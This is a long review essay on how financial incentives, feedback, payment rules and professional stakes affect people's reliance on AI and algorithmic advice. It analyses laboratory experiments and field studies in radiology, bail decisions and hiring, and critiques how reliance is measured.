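People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. One would expect this if beliefs about AI's accuracy affect whether people follow its advice, though people who trust AI more may differ in other ways.

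The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33%. People who consulted the AI followed 72% of its wrong answers with the limit and 75% without. If people mainly follow AI to save effort, the limit should have raised that share. People also consulted the AI slightly less often with the limit, perhaps because typing a question and reading the reply took up some of the 30 seconds.

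The third experiment recruited 450 people through Prolific. One group earned 20 cents for each right answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. If there was only one prize, an entry was worth about 2 cents, so a right answer paid about 20 cents more than a wrong one, as in the film experiments, but nobody could lose money. The other group got no bonus or feedback.

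| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed right advice after asking | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice after asking | 20.0% | 42.3% |

With pay and feedback, people rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and followed slightly more right ones, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. However, the last two rows cover only people who chose to ask, and the bonus may have affected who asked. The two groups of askers may therefore differ in ability or trust in AI.

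The first three rows do not have this problem, and they are less encouraging. Access to a wrong AI lowered accuracy by 12 points compared with working alone when participants had neither pay nor feedback, and by 19 points when they had both. The gap grew because participants with pay and feedback did better when the AI was wrong, but improved more when they had no AI. The increase could be chance, because each participant solved only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm.

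A designer would conclude that the intervention had made people much less dependent on the AI if they looked only at rejected advice, but not if they compared people's accuracy with what those people could achieve alone. This accuracy comparison matches the definition of overreliance more closely when the advice is worse than a person's own judgment.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback alone could have taught people that the AI was unreliable and given them a good reason to check its next answer, since they learned immediately when they had copied a wrong one. Seeing "incorrect" may also have alerted people that the puzzles were trickier than they looked, even when they had not used the AI.

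The 22-point improvement without AI suggests that feedback was responsible for much of the improvement. Enke and colleagues' students in Nairobi improved by only 10 points on similar puzzles when their bonus rose to more than a month's income, and 20 cents is unlikely to have motivated people more than that. However, the two groups of participants were very different, and people at home could have looked up the answers to these well-known puzzles, even though the researchers had told them not to use outside help.

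Shaw and Nave could test the effect of money more directly with their existing data. Nobody had received feedback before the first puzzle, so a difference between the groups on that puzzle would have to come from the bonus or from knowing that feedback was coming. If the paid group started at the same level as the other group and rejected more wrong advice as the puzzles went on, feedback would be the likelier cause.

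Even after feedback, when people asked for the AI's answer and it was wrong, they followed it 58% of the time. Some may have thought checking was not worth the effort. Suppose a participant had worked out that the AI was right half of the time and that she could solve 64% of the puzzles alone. Working alone would raise her accuracy by 14 percentage points, worth about 3 cents per puzzle. At $9 an hour, that is the pay for 11 seconds of work, and the students in Nairobi spent more than two and a half minutes on each of their puzzles. Checking the AI's answer could be quicker than starting from scratch, but 20 cents is still a weak reason to distrust an AI that is right half of the time.

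### A larger bonus for checking facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a stronger incentive. They asked Prolific workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web for evidence and, in some versions, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant judged about 60% of these correctly.

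Workers who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right received a bonus equal to their hourly rate. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of reaching 80% with six ratings, but only a 16% chance with 14, about the hourly average in the experiments without a bonus. The rule therefore rewarded people for rating fewer sentences. It also gave them a reason to be careful, since improving from 70% to 75% over 14 ratings would raise the expected bonus by about seven minutes' pay.

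The bonus made workers slower but not clearly more accurate. Workers without assistance were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one. Those who saw only search results and evidence were right 73.3% of the time with no bonus and 72.4% with one. Those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 69.8% of the time with no bonus and slightly less often with one, though the data are also consistent with an improvement of about 4 points.

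On the sentences that the AI had misjudged, the bonus did raise the accuracy of people without assistance, from 61% to 67%. It did not help people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Their odds of being right on these sentences were 54% lower than those of unassisted workers when there was no bonus, and 67% lower when there was one. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance, but again there is no sign that money reduced overreliance.

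This is weaker evidence than a fully randomized comparison, because the researchers tested the groups that had both assistance and a bonus a week after the others. The groups were also fairly small, typically about 70 workers each. But it is hard to attribute the result to an ineffective bonus, since the bonus made workers spend more time and helped those without assistance on the hardest sentences.

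In *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, Introzzi (2025) similarly reports that higher economic stakes made people take longer to decide but did not noticeably improve their final judgments. The adviser's competence had a larger effect than the stakes on how well people used the advice.

The maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues is the clearest case in which a larger bonus alone reduced overreliance. The researchers had each participant work for both bonuses, 1 cent and 50 cents, because people judge a payment by comparing it with others. The contrast may have made 50 cents seem especially generous. Errors in a maze are also easy to confirm, while a worker checking a plausible argument about a disputed fact may miss an error.

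### Separating mistaken beliefs from lack of effort

These experiments don't show how much of the remaining reliance comes from saving effort and how much from expecting the AI to be right. Separately varying the payment and what participants know about the AI could help answer this. For the film questions, one group would read that the AI had answered only about one in ten similar questions correctly, and another would read nothing about its accuracy. Within each group, half would earn a flat fee and half would gain or lose 10 cents per answer.

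If people copy the AI mainly because of mistaken beliefs, the information should make those with money at stake abstain much more often, while money alone should have little effect. If they copy mainly to save effort, money should matter even without the information. People on a flat fee might keep copying an AI they knew to be wrong, because a wrong answer would cost them nothing.

The information has to be specific. A warning that "the AI can make mistakes" would not be enough, because a person can believe that and still expect the AI to be right 90% of the time. Jain and colleagues warned workers in several places that the assistant could be misleading, but those who saw its reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much.

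A cheaper option is to ask participants, before they see any advice, how many of the six questions they expect the AI to answer correctly. Someone who says five and copies every answer has misjudged the AI, but has not ignored the stakes. If they say two and still copy every answer, with 10 cents at risk on each, they either misunderstood the payments or don't care about them. The question could make people more suspicious of the AI, so the researcher should ask it of a random half and check whether the others behave differently.

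A new study should also use more questions. All five film experiments used the same six, so their 3,132 participants provide much more evidence about how people vary than about how questions vary. A study with 30 questions, some of which the AI answered correctly, could show whether money helps people reject wrong advice in particular or only makes them rely less on all advice.

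## How the form of pay changes reliance

People relied on the AI less when wrong answers to the film questions cost them money, but in an experiment on apartment prices, performance pay made people rely on an algorithm more. In an experiment on distorted photographs, people accepted the AI's answer half the time under one payment rule and 13% of the time under another, although both rules offered the same maximum. Reliance therefore depends on what participants have to do to earn the money as well as how much they can earn.

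### Bonuses that made people neglect a formula

The oldest evidence is the honors experiment in Arkes, Dawes and Christensen's *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (1986). The formula was right 70% of the time, unpaid participants 66%, and participants paid 10 cents per correct prediction 63%. A few overrides of the formula are enough to produce these figures. With only two possible answers, an override is right only when the formula is wrong. If people chose at random which predictions to override, each override would lower their chance of being right from 70% to 30%. Overriding 10% of predictions would then reduce their accuracy to 66%, and overriding 17.5% would reduce it to 63%. The 3-point drop in accuracy with pay cost participants only 0.3 cents per prediction, so they had little chance of noticing it in their earnings.

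Ashton's *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings* (1990) also found that financial incentives could undermine the benefit of a decision aid, apparently because people put the extra effort into their own judgments instead. Its subtitle lists feedback and justification (having to explain one's decisions) along with incentives as pressures with "paradoxical effects".

### Bonuses that raised reliance on an algorithm

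*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026) found the opposite in a much larger experiment. Its 1,489 participants, mostly in their twenties, estimated the nightly prices of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. About a third received no advice. The others made a first estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate and then gave a final one. Half of them read that the advice came from an AI trained on Vienna listings, and the rest read that it also drew on five people who knew the local property market.

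Some participants earned a fixed amount, some earned more for more accurate estimates, and some competed in a tournament. The table shows how much each group's weight of advice, averaged over the ten apartments, differed from that of participants who received a fixed payment and plain AI advice.

| Pay | Advice from an AI | Advice from an AI and human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | (baseline) | +0.05 |
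| Performance | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Tournament | +0.06 | +0.07 |

Participants on tournament pay moved closer to the algorithm's advice than those on fixed pay did. They did so even though a tournament gives someone who wants to win a reason to deviate from the advice, since contestants who all adopt the algorithm's estimate will tie.

Both kinds of incentive also made people spend about five seconds longer per apartment on average. Performance pay added 15 seconds on the first apartment but only 3 seconds on each of the last five. Participants spent nearly all of the extra time on their initial estimates, before they saw any advice, and there is little sign that those estimates became more accurate. People with plain AI advice still moved further toward the algorithm's estimates after spending longer on their own.

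People were right to move toward the algorithm's estimates. When Greiner and colleagues used people's first estimates and the algorithm's estimates to predict the true prices, the algorithm's received about 94% of the combined weight. In their analyses, the baseline weight of advice under fixed pay was between 0.3 and 0.6. People were therefore relying too little on the algorithm, and an increase of 0.10 corrected only part of this underreliance.

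The increase had little effect on accuracy. Among people on fixed pay, AI advice reduced the average error in the nightly price by about 25, in the currency of the listings. Among people with the same advice, performance pay reduced it by another 0.7, a difference that could be due to chance. An early abstract of the study, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, reported that incentives improved performance with and without advice, but later analyses mostly found no significant improvement.

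Greiner and colleagues suspected that large differences between individuals made a gain in accuracy hard to detect. They recalculated the final estimates as if everyone had given the advice the average weight for their group. In this simulation, performance pay reduced the error by about 1.5, while tournament pay still had no significant effect. That reduction is small compared with the benefit of having the advice at all.

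The table also shows why the form of pay matters when testing an intervention. An experimenter would find that mentioning human experts raises the weight of advice by 0.05 with fixed pay, but would find no effect with performance pay. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant only for the first apartment, so the finding needs to be replicated. Still, pay plausibly changed the effect of the intervention, perhaps because people who aren't paid for accuracy respond more to how the advice sounds.

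### Why the two results differ

Chance may explain part of the contrast, since the bonus lowered accuracy by only three percentage points in the honors experiment. The tasks also differed in ways that could reverse the effect of money.

One difference between the tasks is the kind of answer they required. People predicting honors had to choose between the formula's answer and the opposite one, so using their own judgment meant giving up the formula. People estimating a price could work hard on their own number and still use the advice by moving most of the way toward the algorithm's number.

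The order of the steps is another possible explanation. The easiest response was to apply the formula in the honors task and to keep the first estimate in the price task. If a bonus mainly makes people less willing to settle for the easiest response, it should lower reliance in the honors task and raise it in the price task.

Local knowledge does not seem to have been decisive in the price task, where performance pay raised the weight of advice by 0.08 among people who knew Vienna well and by 0.10 among those who didn't. Attitudes to algorithms may also have changed in the decades between the experiments. Neither study can separate these explanations, because neither varied both the pay and the timing of the advice.

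### The same maximum under three payment rules

Holstein and colleagues kept the maximum bonus in their experiment at £1.80 and changed only how participants earned it. Each of the 180 participants saw up to 30 distorted photographs, along with the AI's label for each and its confidence in that label. They then either accepted the label or chose to "solve" the image themselves by picking from 16 categories.

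The baseline rule paid 6p for any correct answer. The static bonus rule paid 3p for a correct answer and another 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the image. The dynamic bonus rule paid 3p for a correct answer and, on the half of the images where the AI's confidence was below 50%, another 6p for solving.

| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
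| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Holstein and colleagues counted only accepted labels as reliance, and on that measure the static bonus reduced reliance by 37.5 percentage points. But a participant could collect the bonus by choosing "solve" and then selecting the label the AI had just shown. This doubled the payment for a correct answer from 3p to 6p. The second screen no longer showed the AI's label, but it is easy to remember a label for a few seconds.

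Some solved answers matched the AI's even under the baseline rule, when there was no bonus to collect, so not every matching answer was copied. But solved answers matched the AI's far more often with the static bonus, and some participants wrote that they chose to solve images for the money even when they agreed with the AI.

Reliance falls much less if it is measured by how often the final answer matched the AI's, by either route. This result depends on whether the percentages of matching solutions refer to all images or only to those that participants chose to solve.

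| Final answer matched the AI's | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the percentages refer to all images | 68% | 58% | 52% |
| If they refer only to solved images | 59% | 52% | 45% |

On either reading, the static bonus reduced agreement with the AI by 7 to 9 points. These figures are rough because Holstein and colleagues used weighted averages, which gave the most weight to participants who almost always or almost never accepted the AI's label. The 13.0% is also a weighted average.

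The results by image type support the same interpretation. On images where the AI usually did better than people, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 29.7% with the static bonus and 52.3% with the dynamic one, which Holstein and colleagues call underreliance. But accuracy on those images rose from 81.4% to 84.1% and 87.1%, respectively. If participants had really been rejecting many more of the AI's correct answers, their accuracy should have fallen.

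The static bonus also rewarded solving more than its designers intended. They assumed that solving an image would take 20 seconds, so someone who solved every image would finish 15 in the five minutes allowed, while someone who accepted the AI's labels could finish 30. For the two to earn the same if both were right half the time, each correct answer from solving had to pay twice as much. But participants with the static bonus completed about 27 images, which means they spent no more than about 11 seconds on each. At that speed, someone who solved every image and was right half the time would earn about 81p, compared with 45p for accepting all 30 labels. Choosing "solve" almost every time was therefore a sensible response to the payment rule and is weak evidence of what people thought of the AI.

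### Small gains in accuracy

Holstein and colleagues report that the static bonus significantly lowered accuracy and the dynamic bonus significantly raised it. Both claims are doubtful. The dynamic bonus improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, that would normally give a t statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 0.5, and significance requires roughly 2. They report 5.0, probably because their weighting procedure made the sample seem much larger than it was. The fall in acceptance is far too large to be due to chance by either calculation.

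The dynamic bonus looked most useful on images where people usually did better than the AI. Accuracy on those images rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, but with 60 people per group, that difference would probably not be significant in an ordinary test either. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more participants.

The dynamic rule also slowed people down and increased the mental effort they reported. Multiplying the number of images completed by accuracy gives roughly 16.3 correct answers per person with the baseline rule, 17.0 with the static bonus and 15.4 with the dynamic bonus. An employer who wants the most correct cases per hour might prefer one of the other rules. The dynamic rule could still be worthwhile if each error is expensive.

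### How to read a reported level of reliance

Any level of reliance describes behavior under a particular payment rule and measure. People who accepted the AI's label 50.5% of the time might not do so if they were paid the same amount for something else. Reviewers should be especially cautious when researchers pay for the same action they use to measure reliance. For example, a bonus for choosing "solve" will lead more people to choose it, whether or not they think independently.

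Researchers can check for this problem before the experiment by asking whether two participants who give identical final answers could earn different amounts by clicking different buttons. If so, they should report final agreement with the AI as well as clicks. Collecting a first answer before showing the advice makes copying harder, but participants may then put less effort into that first answer. In the apartment experiment, people who knew advice was coming spent about six seconds less on their first estimate than people who received no advice.

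For most studies, paying only for the accuracy of the final answer is safer than adding a bonus for independent work. Paying for accuracy still rewards people who accept advice to save effort, but it doesn't pay them to hide that they did. The bonus makes sense if the study is about that bonus, or if an employer plans to introduce one.

### Pressure from losses

In *Raising the Stakes*, an early attempt to create pressure in an experiment on AI advice, Haduong and Smith (2024) described the bonus as money that participants could lose. Crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's prediction and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. One group received a fixed payment. The other could lose 80 cents per error from a $2 bonus on "high stakes" reviews and 10 cents per error from a $1 bonus on "low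 stakes" reviews.

The high and low stakes differed less than they appear to. Three errors wiped out the whole $2 bonus, and participants were right only 48% of the time. Someone with that accuracy has about a 12% chance of keeping any of the bonus over eight reviews. Raising accuracy from 48% to 58% would add about 12 cents to the expected bonus on the high-stakes reviews and 8 cents on the low-stakes ones. The researchers also topped up everyone's pay to $10 to guarantee a fair wage, so the pressure came from what participants believed they might lose.

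In the first experiment, 85 people remained after the researchers removed poor responses. Those who could lose bonus money changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6% for those on fixed pay. They were also significantly more likely to switch to correct advice, though the effect was tiny, and they were better at resisting wrong advice. Accuracy was 49% with the bonus and 48% without it.

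Another 76 people also saw highlighted words meant to explain each prediction. This time, those who could lose money changed slightly fewer answers than the others (11.5% versus 12.6%), and accuracy again did not improve. The researchers had rejected about 75% of all submissions, many for inattention or for using AI in written responses, so the remaining participants may not represent the workers they recruited. Haduong and Smith conclude that higher stakes made reliance more appropriate, but accuracy should have improved if participants were using the advice better.

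A newer experiment should provide better evidence about penalties. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a registered study of 400 people who count objects in images. They earn 25 cents per correct answer and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents per error, depending on their group. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so always following it would earn an average of 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per image. Data collection was due to end in October 2026.

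Unlike most earlier studies, this experiment asks participants how accurate they think the AI is and records separately whether they look at a recommendation and whether they use it. The question about accuracy lets the researchers distinguish a response to the penalty from a mistaken belief about the AI. With about 133 people per penalty, the experiment has good power to detect differences between penalties in the AI's effect on accuracy only if they are about 5 percentage points or larger. Only one of the three rounds counts for payment, so the average stakes are a third of the advertised amounts.

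### Responsibility and recognition

Many people who use AI advice at work earn the same salary whether or not a particular decision is right. They may care more about having to explain a mistake, losing a colleague's respect or harming a client. If these concerns affect reliance differently than a bonus does, a bonus is a poor substitute for them in an experiment.

Ashton's work suggests that requiring people to justify their decisions might not always help. Having to explain a decision can make people examine the advice more carefully, but it can also make them choose whatever is easiest to defend, which will be the AI's recommendation in some workplaces and the employee's own professional judgment in others.

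There is little direct evidence about AI. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 study by Gazit, Arazy and Hertz in which responsibility overrode logical reasoning among business managers and made their reliance less appropriate. But the managers only answered a survey about what they would do.

Social influence can also be useful without making anyone responsible for harm. Holstein and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Shaw, Horton and Chen in which crowd workers judged more accurately when they were paid and prompted to consider their peers' responses than when they were only paid. Kaur and colleagues mention badges, game-like features and recognition on the platform as other alternatives to money. A badge gives participants a reason to do well, but it doesn't make them explain their mistakes, as a doctor who misses a tumor has to.

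An experimenter could study accountability by telling a random half of the participants that they will have to explain several decisions to a knowledgeable interviewer, and then holding those interviews. Participants should not know whether the interviewer favors the AI, because they might then try to agree with the interviewer. Randomly assigning performance pay within each half would show whether accountability changes reliance in the same way as money.

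### Does performance pay move people toward accuracy?

The honors experiment contradicts the idea that performance pay makes people rely more on good advice and less on bad advice, although the apartment and film experiments fit it. Pay may instead move people away from whatever response takes the least effort.

| Task | Advice | Easiest response | Reliance with performance pay | Accuracy with performance pay |
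|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honors | usually right | use the formula | fell | fell slightly |
| Apartment prices | much better than people's own estimates | keep the first estimate | rose | no clear change |
| Film questions | usually wrong | copy the AI | fell | rose |
| Hotel reviews, no explanation | right half the time | keep the first answer | rose | no clear change |

The effort explanation fits the direction of all four changes in reliance, but it is easy to fit an explanation to four results after seeing them. It also does not predict the small fall in switching when the hotel reviews came with explanations. Which response is easiest is a judgment about each task, since none of these experiments measured how much effort each option took.

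The evidence that pay improves accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it changes reliance. Lower reliance came with clearly more correct answers only in the film experiments. In the apartment experiment, people moved in the right direction but without a clear gain in accuracy. Shaw and Nave's participants became better at telling right advice from wrong, but they had received feedback as well as money.

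An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving everyone good advice and randomly varying both the pay and whether people see the advice before or after giving a first answer. If performance pay makes people more accurate, it should raise reliance in both cases. If it mainly makes them less likely to choose the easiest response, it should raise reliance when the advice comes after the first answer and lower it when the advice comes before.

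## Comparing the laboratory with decisions that have real consequences

When people call a professional's decision "high-stakes", they usually mean the stakes for others. A radiologist who misses a blood clot in a patient's lung may cause a death, but her salary that month stays the same, so the stakes are much higher for the patient than for her. A judge who detains a harmless defendant stays free, and the employer pays for most of a manager's hiring mistakes.

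For the decider, those stakes are only one part of β, the penalty for a wrong answer in Holstein and colleagues' model:

β = own loss + a × loss to others

Here *a* is the weight she gives to other people's losses. It is high for a conscientious doctor and may be lower for a tired one at the end of a shift. The possibility of a lawsuit adds to her own loss unevenly, because if she dismisses an AI warning that turns out to be right, there is a record that she ignored it. Real stakes can therefore make people more likely to follow the advice, as well as encourage accuracy.

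Researchers often apply four laboratory findings to decisions that have real consequences: people give advice too little weight, they avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, they accept wrong advice, and explanations or prompts to think make them accept it less often. The evidence from professionals and daily life differs a good deal among the four.

### Too little weight on good advice

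The most detailed evidence on professionals comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients, with and without an AI system's estimate of how likely each abnormality was. The radiologists knew that the cases were old and that their mistakes could not harm patients. The researchers used the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

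The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. They did not ignore it. With the AI's estimate on the screen, their own estimates were 18% closer to it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

log odds after advice = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (own log odds)

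Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own assessment (d). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's evidence is four times as likely if there is an abnormality as if there isn't. She should raise her estimate to 50%, but with the estimated weights she raises it only to 30%.

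Underweighting the AI's estimate would not by itself have made anyone worse off. But they also mistakenly treated the estimate as separate evidence, when they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. As a result, the AI helped when it was confident that nothing was wrong but hurt when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people underweighted the AI's advice, in an experiment where the AI gave a recommendation in words instead of a probability. The finding therefore doesn't seem to depend on radiologists' training or on precise percentages, but it does depend on how accuracy is measured. When Agarwal and colleagues judged everyone by the average opinion of the other participants instead of the five experts, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, so the case for following it more closely is much weaker on that measure.

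The researchers also offered some participants, chosen at random, a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this incentive was weaker than it looks. They set the rule so that about 30% of pilot participants would win. If the lottery behind the rule was equally likely to draw any outcome, a typical participant who cut her squared error by a tenth would raise her chance of winning from 30% to 37%. That increase is worth $8.40, or 14 cents for each of 60 patients. The researchers paid the radiologists' companies a piece rate of $7.50 to $13, presumably per patient, and a case took under three minutes, so 14 cents pays for a few seconds of work.

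Agarwal and colleagues report no significant effect of the bonus, based on a joint test of its four terms. However, one of the four is relevant to interactive hypothetical bias. When radiologists had only the X-ray, seeing the AI's estimate moved their own estimates 3.3 percentage points closer to the AI's without the bonus and 5.4 points closer with it, a difference of 2.1 points (standard error 0.8). Their accuracy did not change. This matches the apartment experiment, where pay also raised reliance on good advice without a clear gain in accuracy, but a single significant term among many is weak evidence.

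Outside the laboratory, researchers have studied underweighting of advice by looking at overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) examined bail judges who could override a risk score's recommendation, and estimated that about 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they did. Those errors harmed defendants and possible victims. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) followed 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires, which mostly hurt the employer. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants lowered profits on average by overriding stocking software, though their overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing.

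In these results, as in the laboratory, people who can override a good algorithm do it too often, even when their decisions have consequences for others. Researchers can't compare how much people underuse the advice in the two settings, because they can't compute a weight of advice from an override. A judge may also have an aim that the risk score leaves out, such as sparing a defendant who would lose a job in detention. In that case, an override that looks like a mistake to the researcher reflects a difference in aims.

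### Agreement is not reliance

Hospital records seem to offer a more direct test. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied a hospital system that introduced AI software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. More than 30% of patients with the condition die if untreated, compared with fewer than 10% of those treated. The data cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans, 62,915 of them from after the software was introduced. Radiologists agreed with the software in 84% of cases when it reported a clot and in 97% when it reported none.

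Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. But the figures would be nearly the same if radiologists never saw the AI's results. Suppose 10% of scans show a clot, and the AI and the radiologist each catch 93% of clots and clear 99% of healthy scans, with independent mistakes. Without seeing the AI's results, the radiologist would agree with 85% of the positive ones and 98% of the negative ones. The gap arises because clots are rare, so false alarms make up a much larger share of the positive results than missed clots do of the negative ones.

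The hospital study cannot show how much weight radiologists gave the AI, because nobody recorded what they thought when the alert arrived. They had usually opened the scan by then. The share of scans in which they diagnosed a clot hardly changed, from 10.1% before the software was introduced to 10.3% after. Either the AI changed few diagnoses, or it added about as many as it removed.

Later scans don't show who was right either. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, both the AI and the radiologist found no clot in 54% of the repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot by then. Doctors also choose whom to scan again, so these patients are not typical.

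### Avoiding algorithms after an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, some of them wrong, became less willing to tie their pay to it, even when it had done better than the human alternative. If this "algorithm aversion" were the main way people responded to errors at work, they would rely on a system less as they saw more of its mistakes.

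At the hospitals, by contrast, radiologists rejected the AI's positive results less often over time, from nearly 30% in the first year to about 12% by the second. Their rejections fell despite many apparent false alarms that could have reduced their trust in the AI. Over the whole period, they disagreed with a positive result on 1.7% of scans, or about 1,070 scans.

The fall could mean that radiologists learned how good the AI was, or that they stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they add that fear of liability may have made radiologists more likely to agree with the AI. The company also improved the software's interface during the study, and five of the eight sites joined at least ten months after the first three. The later figures therefore come partly from different radiologists using a somewhat different product.

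A few radiologists may have turned against the AI. Among those who disagreed with it most, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30%, then rose to about 50% by the fifth year. I would not make much of this, because the median radiologist saw only roughly seven AI flags a year, based on 5.4 scans a month in the AI period and a flag on about one scan in nine. At that volume, rejecting three or four flags in a year gives a rejection rate of about half.

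The two settings also differ in what people can do. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose between an algorithm and a human forecast, while the radiologists got an orange alert whether they wanted it or not. A closer test would follow the same radiologist from one flag to the next. She would be showing aversion if, on equally difficult scans, she were less likely to accept a flag after a confirmed false alarm than after a confirmed clot. The overall decline is compatible with such a reaction if the reaction wears off.

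### Accepting wrong advice

Researchers can measure how often professionals accept wrong advice only if they know the advice was wrong. They can deliberately give wrong advice about old cases, but not about a patient awaiting a diagnosis, so the best evidence on such errors comes from studies in which the experts' mistakes harmed nobody.

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

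| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong. But the table compares wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show how accurate the readers would have been without advice. If inexperienced readers would have rated 50% of the images correctly alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 points and right advice raised it by 30. The 60-point drop would then be twice the harm done by the wrong advice.

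In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans from 20 cases with and without AI. In the cases where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each figure is based on 30 readings, apparently by three people, so the pattern by experience could easily be different in another sample.

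The choice of comparison matters even more in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The analysis of automation bias counted 93 diagnoses that matched an incorrect AI diagnosis. In 81 of them, the pathologist was also wrong without AI. In the other 12 (13%), the pathologist was right without AI and wrong with it. The older measure of overreliance, which ignores answers given without AI, would have counted all 93.

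An AI's errors of omission may be harder to resist than its false alarms. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a study in *Radiology* found that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those images less. These trained readers behaved as one would expect of people who use advice to decide where to direct their effort.

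Wrong advice can also mislead people when they don't think it came from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy with or without the AI label.

Professionals accept wrong advice, as crowd workers do, although the size of the effect varies from almost nothing to more than half of cases. The decisions in these experiments had no real consequences, so the results don't show whether the same is true of decisions that do. Radiologists might look harder if a patient's life depended on it, or they might look less hard, since real worklists are longer and wrong suggestions rarer.

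### Explanations and prompts to think

Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether interventions help people tell good AI advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted 7 in which interventions improved this ability, 5 in which they made it worse and 6 in which they had no explicit effect. A field study could therefore contradict some of these experiments whatever it found.

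With each alert, the embolism software gives a kind of explanation by showing the image on which it detected the clot, with a heat map over the suspicious area. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over this preview.

| Previews the radiologist looked at | Agreement when the AI reported a clot |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

If looking at the explanation simply helped people reject false alarms, agreement should fall steadily down the table. The researchers suggest that radiologists in the top row ignore the AI and those in the bottom row examine its findings critically. That is possible, but radiologists chose how often to look, and those who doubted a flag had more reason to do so, so we can't tell from the figures what effect the heat map had.

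Such explanations are limited, though, because the software shows a heat map only when the AI has found something. When it misses a clot, the radiologist sees a grey indicator and has nothing to check. Highlighting worked in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues because every answer, including the wrong ones, came with a route. To transfer that result to a hospital, a designer would need to consider how the software could explain a negative result.

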